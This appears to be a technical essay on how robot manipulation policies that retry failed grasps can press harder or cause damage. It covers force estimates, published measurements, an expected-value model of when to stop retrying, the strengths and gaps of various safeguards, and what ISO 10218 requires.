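The stiffness k is the force per metre of gap. If the policy commands a position 3 cm below a tabletop and k is 1,000 N/m, the arm presses on the table with 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 N, roughly the weight of a 3 kg object. With a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, the same mistake produces 150 N, if the motors are strong enough.

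An identical retry leaves the gap unchanged, so the robot should press about as hard as it did on the first attempt. The force grows if the gap or the stiffness increases.

The arm may push harder at each step because the controller accumulates commands. Suppose a policy commands 1 cm of downward movement at each step while an object blocks the arm, and the controller applies 10 N for each centimetre between the arm and its target. If the controller adds each movement to the arm's measured position, the gap stays at 1 cm and the force at 10 N. If it adds each movement to the previous target instead, the gap reaches 5 cm after five steps and the force reaches 50 N. Some controllers also sum the gap over time, which increases the force even when the target stays still.

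A robot that changes its motion after a failed attempt can also press harder. In the chopstick test with MEM, a robot that had closed its gripper too high had to reach lower on the next attempt. But if the gripper was too high because it had hit something, reaching lower would make it press harder on the obstacle. The two situations may look much the same in camera images.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pauses a VLA policy after a failure and runs a programmed recovery skill, which finds the object and tries to grasp it. In three failed recoveries with a simulated bottle of barbecue sauce, the skill, not the VLA policy, made six grasp attempts. Each time, it planned a contact height of 66 mm, but the gripper jammed at 109 to 113 mm. The skill is designed to grasp along the object's short axis first and then its long axis, so it could change the orientation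 of the grasp while repeating the faulty height.

The gripper stopped 43 to 47 mm short of its target. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, that gap would produce 43 to 47 N of force. Wang and colleagues measured heights but did not report forces for these grasps, so the simulated arm may have pressed harder or less hard than this estimate.

After this round, a vision-language model reviewed the failures and raised the planned height to 110 mm. The gripper then reached its target, but the bottle often slipped during the lift, and only 3 of the 17 remaining episodes succeeded. At 105 mm, 11 of the remaining 14 succeeded. The usable range was apparently narrow, with jamming below it and slipping above it. On the real robot, lowering the grasp by 2 cm instead and allowing up to three attempts raised success from 9 to 18 out of 20, although this test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

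### Measured forces and missing incident reports

Several papers measure the force that learned policies apply. *SPECOLA* (2026) tested two VLA policies on pressing a stove button. The contact force exceeded 140 N in 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successful runs and 47 of π0.5's 50. Most of these peaks were brief. A more lenient rule allowed forces between 140 and 280 N for up to half a second, but 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs and 12 of π0.5's still broke it, mostly with sustained presses. A benchmark that counts only successes would not record these forces. However, the 140 N limit comes from rules on contact with people, so exceeding it on a button doesn't mean that anything broke.

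Cameras often give little indication of force. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter* (2025) compares imitation-learned policies that pull an object out from among others. A policy with only cameras failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for a policy that also received force measurements. The second policy's success rate was 80% higher in relative terms, largely because it failed less often from excessive force. Too much caution can instead make a policy run out of time. This happened to some other versions, often because they pulled away from objects when there was no large force.

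Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) ran almost 2,500 real trials for *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*. They distinguish policies that make imprecise corrections from those that fail to respond to contact forces. A training method that addresses both problems, partly by giving the policy a history of recent forces, averaged 66% success on five tasks, compared with 41% for the best earlier method.

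These results are good evidence that learned policies can press too hard or ignore resistance. They don't show whether force rises from one attempt to the next, because they describe whole runs.

The closest example of increasing force is deliberate. In *Tactile-VLA* (2025), a robot wipes a board with a default force, checks the result, and adjusts the force if necessary. Pressing harder is sensible if marks remain, so a rule against any increase in force would prevent useful retries as well as dangerous ones.

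Published reports of a VLA policy breaking an object, damaging itself or injuring someone during a retry are hard to find. This is only weak evidence of safety, because laboratories tend to use sturdy objects and a person often stops a trial before anything breaks. Many tests also score a crushed cup the same as a missed one. A useful report would give the peak force of each attempt and the condition of the objects afterwards.

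### Damage that one retry or many can cause

A robot can end a task without breaking anything by moving an object out of reach. In later sessions of *Practice Is Not Free*, a person had to step in when the robot knocked the cube away. In the two sessions with a limit on retries, these cases took up 7.1 of the 10.4 seconds of human time per success. A single repair took 130 seconds. The totals don't show how often the robot knocked the cube away on a retry rather than a first attempt.

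A change that improves the second grasp can spoil the next step. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, the language model tried to fix an ineffective retry by changing the position offset on the second grasp attempt. The robot had to stack one cube on another, and the program used the same offset to place the cube, so the change moved the placement by 1.5 cm and caused new failures. The success rate was 76%, below the model's prediction of about 85%. It rose to 83% after the model used separate offsets for grasping and placing.

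A spill changes the task. If the first grasp tips a full cup, the table is wet, the cup may be slippery, and there may be water near the robot's electronics. Grasping the cup again may spread the water. Zhao and colleagues' distinction between retries and resets applies here, but as well as setting the cup upright, the robot would need to recognise the water and either dry the table or call someone.

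Slower damage comes from heat and wear. In an electric motor, torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. A motor that pushes twice as hard therefore produces about four times as much heat. If the arm is jammed, the motor heats up without moving it, and may not have time to cool if the pauses between attempts are short.

*Practice Is Not Free* uses total joint rotation as a rough measure of wear. Under its basic rule, each success required 7,690 degrees of rotation across all joints, or about 21 full turns. The paper hasn't yet related this figure to motor current or temperature. The experimenters had to re-seat the arm's wrist link after the first two sessions, but they don't attribute this to retries.

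### When another attempt is no longer worthwhile

The risk of damage can set a stopping point in the same way as a time penalty. In the example with two equally common kinds of scene (p = 0.6 in one and 0 in the other), the chance that the next attempt succeeds after k failures is

0.6 × 0.4ᵏ / (0.4ᵏ + 1)

The fraction is the probability that the scene is workable, given the failures so far. For the first four attempts, the formula gives 0.30, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04.

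Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of causing damage that cancels out the value of ten completed tasks. The expected loss per attempt is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 completed tasks. The expected benefit exceeds this loss for the first two attempts but not for the third, so the robot should stop after two failures. Because the chance of success keeps falling, the prospect of a fourth attempt doesn't justify making the third.

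The totals for different limits confirm this:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success | Average attempts made | Expected damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 2.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.83 | 0.58 | −0.08 |

A third attempt does little harm on average, but allowing up to ten attempts is worse than never trying. With that limit, the robot would succeed in half of the scenes and spend most of its attempts failing in the other half.

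The best limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change to the example | Attempts worth making |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Risk of damage is 0.3% per attempt | 4 |
| Risk of damage is 2% per attempt | 1 |
| Risk starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt | 1 |
| Damage costs as much as 50 completed tasks | 0 |
| 80% of scenes are workable | 4 |
| Every scene has p = 0.3 | No limit |
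| A person takes over when the robot stops, which is worth half a completed task | 1 |

The row with the doubling risk is relevant to a robot that presses harder on each retry. Each attempt is riskier and less likely to succeed than the last, so the robot should stop sooner.

Switching to a different strategy can make another attempt worthwhile. Suppose a second type of grasp works 60% of the time in scenes where the first never works, and never works in other scenes. After the first grasp fails once, there is a 71% chance that only the second can work, so switching has a 43% chance of success, compared with 17% for repeating the first grasp. A robot that can switch should therefore use different thresholds for repeating an attempt and for trying a different one.

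*Practice Is Not Free* tested a fixed limit on a real robot, which called a person after two consecutive failures at the same task. Immediately after a failed attempt to place the cube in the tray, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%, 95% interval 36–82%), compared with 60% overall. This resembles the row with the same p in every scene, where a limit helps little. With the limit, 66% of attempts succeeded and failures took up 36% of execution time, compared with 79% and 27% without it. With only five sessions, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the limit saved robot time.

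The reason an attempt failed also helps predict whether a retry will work. Sharma and colleagues found that after a wrong approach, the next try succeeded 22% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After an imprecise movement, Sol's next try succeeded 9% of the time. With a penalty of 0.10 per attempt, Astra should retry after a wrong approach and Sol should stop after either kind of failure. When an agent had acted on the wrong object, its next try never succeeded in any of the six combinations of model and interface. These retries were rare, but after acting on the wrong object, a robot should probably identify the object again before it touches anything.

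To limit the number of attempts a VLA policy makes, a developer would need similar figures and an estimate of the risk of damage, which is harder to measure. Even if nothing breaks in 100 attempts, the true risk could be as high as about 3% per attempt, enough to lower the limit from two attempts to one or none.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

Developers can combine several safeguards, because each one responds to a different sign of trouble:

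| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt limit | Series of recognised failures | Failures the system doesn't detect, and damage before the limit |
| Time limit | Any loop, including hovering | Damage before time runs out |
| Force limit | Jams and hard presses | Gentle loops, spills and light pushes |
| Progress monitor | Stalls and state mismatches that the cameras show | Hidden forces and damage too sudden to stop |
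| Handing over to a person | Unusual problems that the person recognises | Damage before the person responds |

A limit on attempts works only if the system counts them reliably. It may never count a failed grasp if the robot hovers above a cube without closing its gripper. It may also wrongly restart the count if it treats a reworded instruction as a new task. *Body and Soul* (2026) avoids this by keeping the count when the instruction changes. After two verified failures at the same step, such as two missed grasps, a vision-language model may take over from the VLA policy for a limited period. The model can take over sooner if the robot drops an object, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong thing.

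The system in *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026) also responds differently to different failures. If the gripper comes up empty, the robot retries until it reaches a fixed limit on attempts, then asks the user. After a slip, a weak grip, a stall or a timeout, it normally ends the trial. This rule is cautious, since a stall may mean that something is resisting the arm, but it would also prevent some useful recoveries, such as GEN-1's regrasp of a slipping washer.

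Force limits vary widely. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) ends a simulated trial after three consecutive readings above 30 N, so that one noisy reading doesn't stop the robot. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm exerts 30 N when it is held 3 cm from its commanded position. The system also adjusts the arm's stiffness about every half second, which can reduce the force before it reaches the limit.

*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) sets a separate force limit for each task from 50 demonstrations. The limit is 10 N above the 99th percentile of the demonstrations' peak forces, and never below 50 N. This lets the robot press firmly where the task requires it. With so few demonstrations, however, the limit depends heavily on the one or two roughest.

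A force limit also would not detect a robot that gradually pushes everything else off the table. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore counts it as a safety violation if an object that isn't part of the task moves more than 5 mm. It also sets thresholds for the force between arm and furniture, the torque in the joints, and slipping in the grip. Recording these measurements for each attempt would show whether retries were becoming more disruptive.

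Wang and colleagues combine a progress monitor with a safety shield. The monitor, a vision-language model, compares the scene with an image from the start of the step and can trigger recovery if the robot gets stuck. The shield predicts the next five movements and allows only those that keep a set distance from obstacles. In simulation, adding the shield to a version of π0.5 already trained on safe demonstrations cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. The share in which the robot succeeded safely hardly changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%.

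But the shield has to allow contact with the object the robot is meant to grasp, the surface beneath it and the destination, or no grasp would be possible. It therefore doesn't stop a gripper from pressing too hard on the bottle, and only a force limit or a change in the grasp would address that problem.

Handing over to a person takes their attention, and the benefit depends on how quickly they respond. In *Practice Is Not Free*, the limit of two failures stopped the robot three times. In one of those cases, a person would have had to step in anyway. The other two stops were unnecessary, but with someone already nearby, they added only 0.8 seconds of human time per success. Unnecessary stops would be a much greater burden if one person supervised 20 robots or had to travel to a customer's home.

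### What ISO 10218 requires

In 2025, ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its use with grippers, workpieces and other machinery. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that both parts became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can presume that its machine meets the directive's requirements for the hazards they cover.

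The standard requires several ways to stop a robot. An emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions. A protective stop must end the functions that a protective device controls, for example when a person enters a guarded area. The revision also calls for a normal stop that brings the machine to rest safely, without unintentionally releasing its load. A robot that stops when it reaches its retry limit, for example, shouldn't drop the cup. Even after a stop, a jammed arm that holds its position may keep pressing.

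These stops must meet set levels of reliability. The default for a protective stop is performance level d, which is stricter than the level c required for an emergency stop. Such a requirement would probably be hard to meet with a vision-language model that monitors for failures, so the model can supplement a certified stop but not replace it.

The rules on force mainly concern contact with people, and a force that is safe for a person's arm may still crush a paper cup. For robots that work without a fence and rely on limited force for safety, Part 2 gives limits for both force and pressure. Pressure matters where an edge concentrates a small force on a small area. The limits also distinguish between a person whom the robot clamps in place and one who can move away. ISO puts these limits in an informative annex, so they are guidance rather than binding requirements.

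Part 1 now has a separate class, Class I, for weak robots, which have to meet less demanding control requirements. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s. The class depends on what the arm can physically do, so limiting a stronger arm in software wouldn't qualify it for Class I.

Neither part's table of contents has a heading on repeated attempts or suggests a general limit on them, such as two attempts after a jam. The closest heading is the restart interlock, which concerns starting again after a stop, while a retry usually happens during continuous automatic operation. Companies that integrate robots into workplaces must assess the risks of each application, and this assessment could lead to a limit on retries.

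The standard also leaves out many of the places where developers hope to use generalist robots. According to ISO, Part 2 doesn't apply to consumer products in the home or to service robots in places open to the public. It would cover a robot packing boxes in a factory closed to the public, but not one putting cups on a shelf in someone's kitchen.
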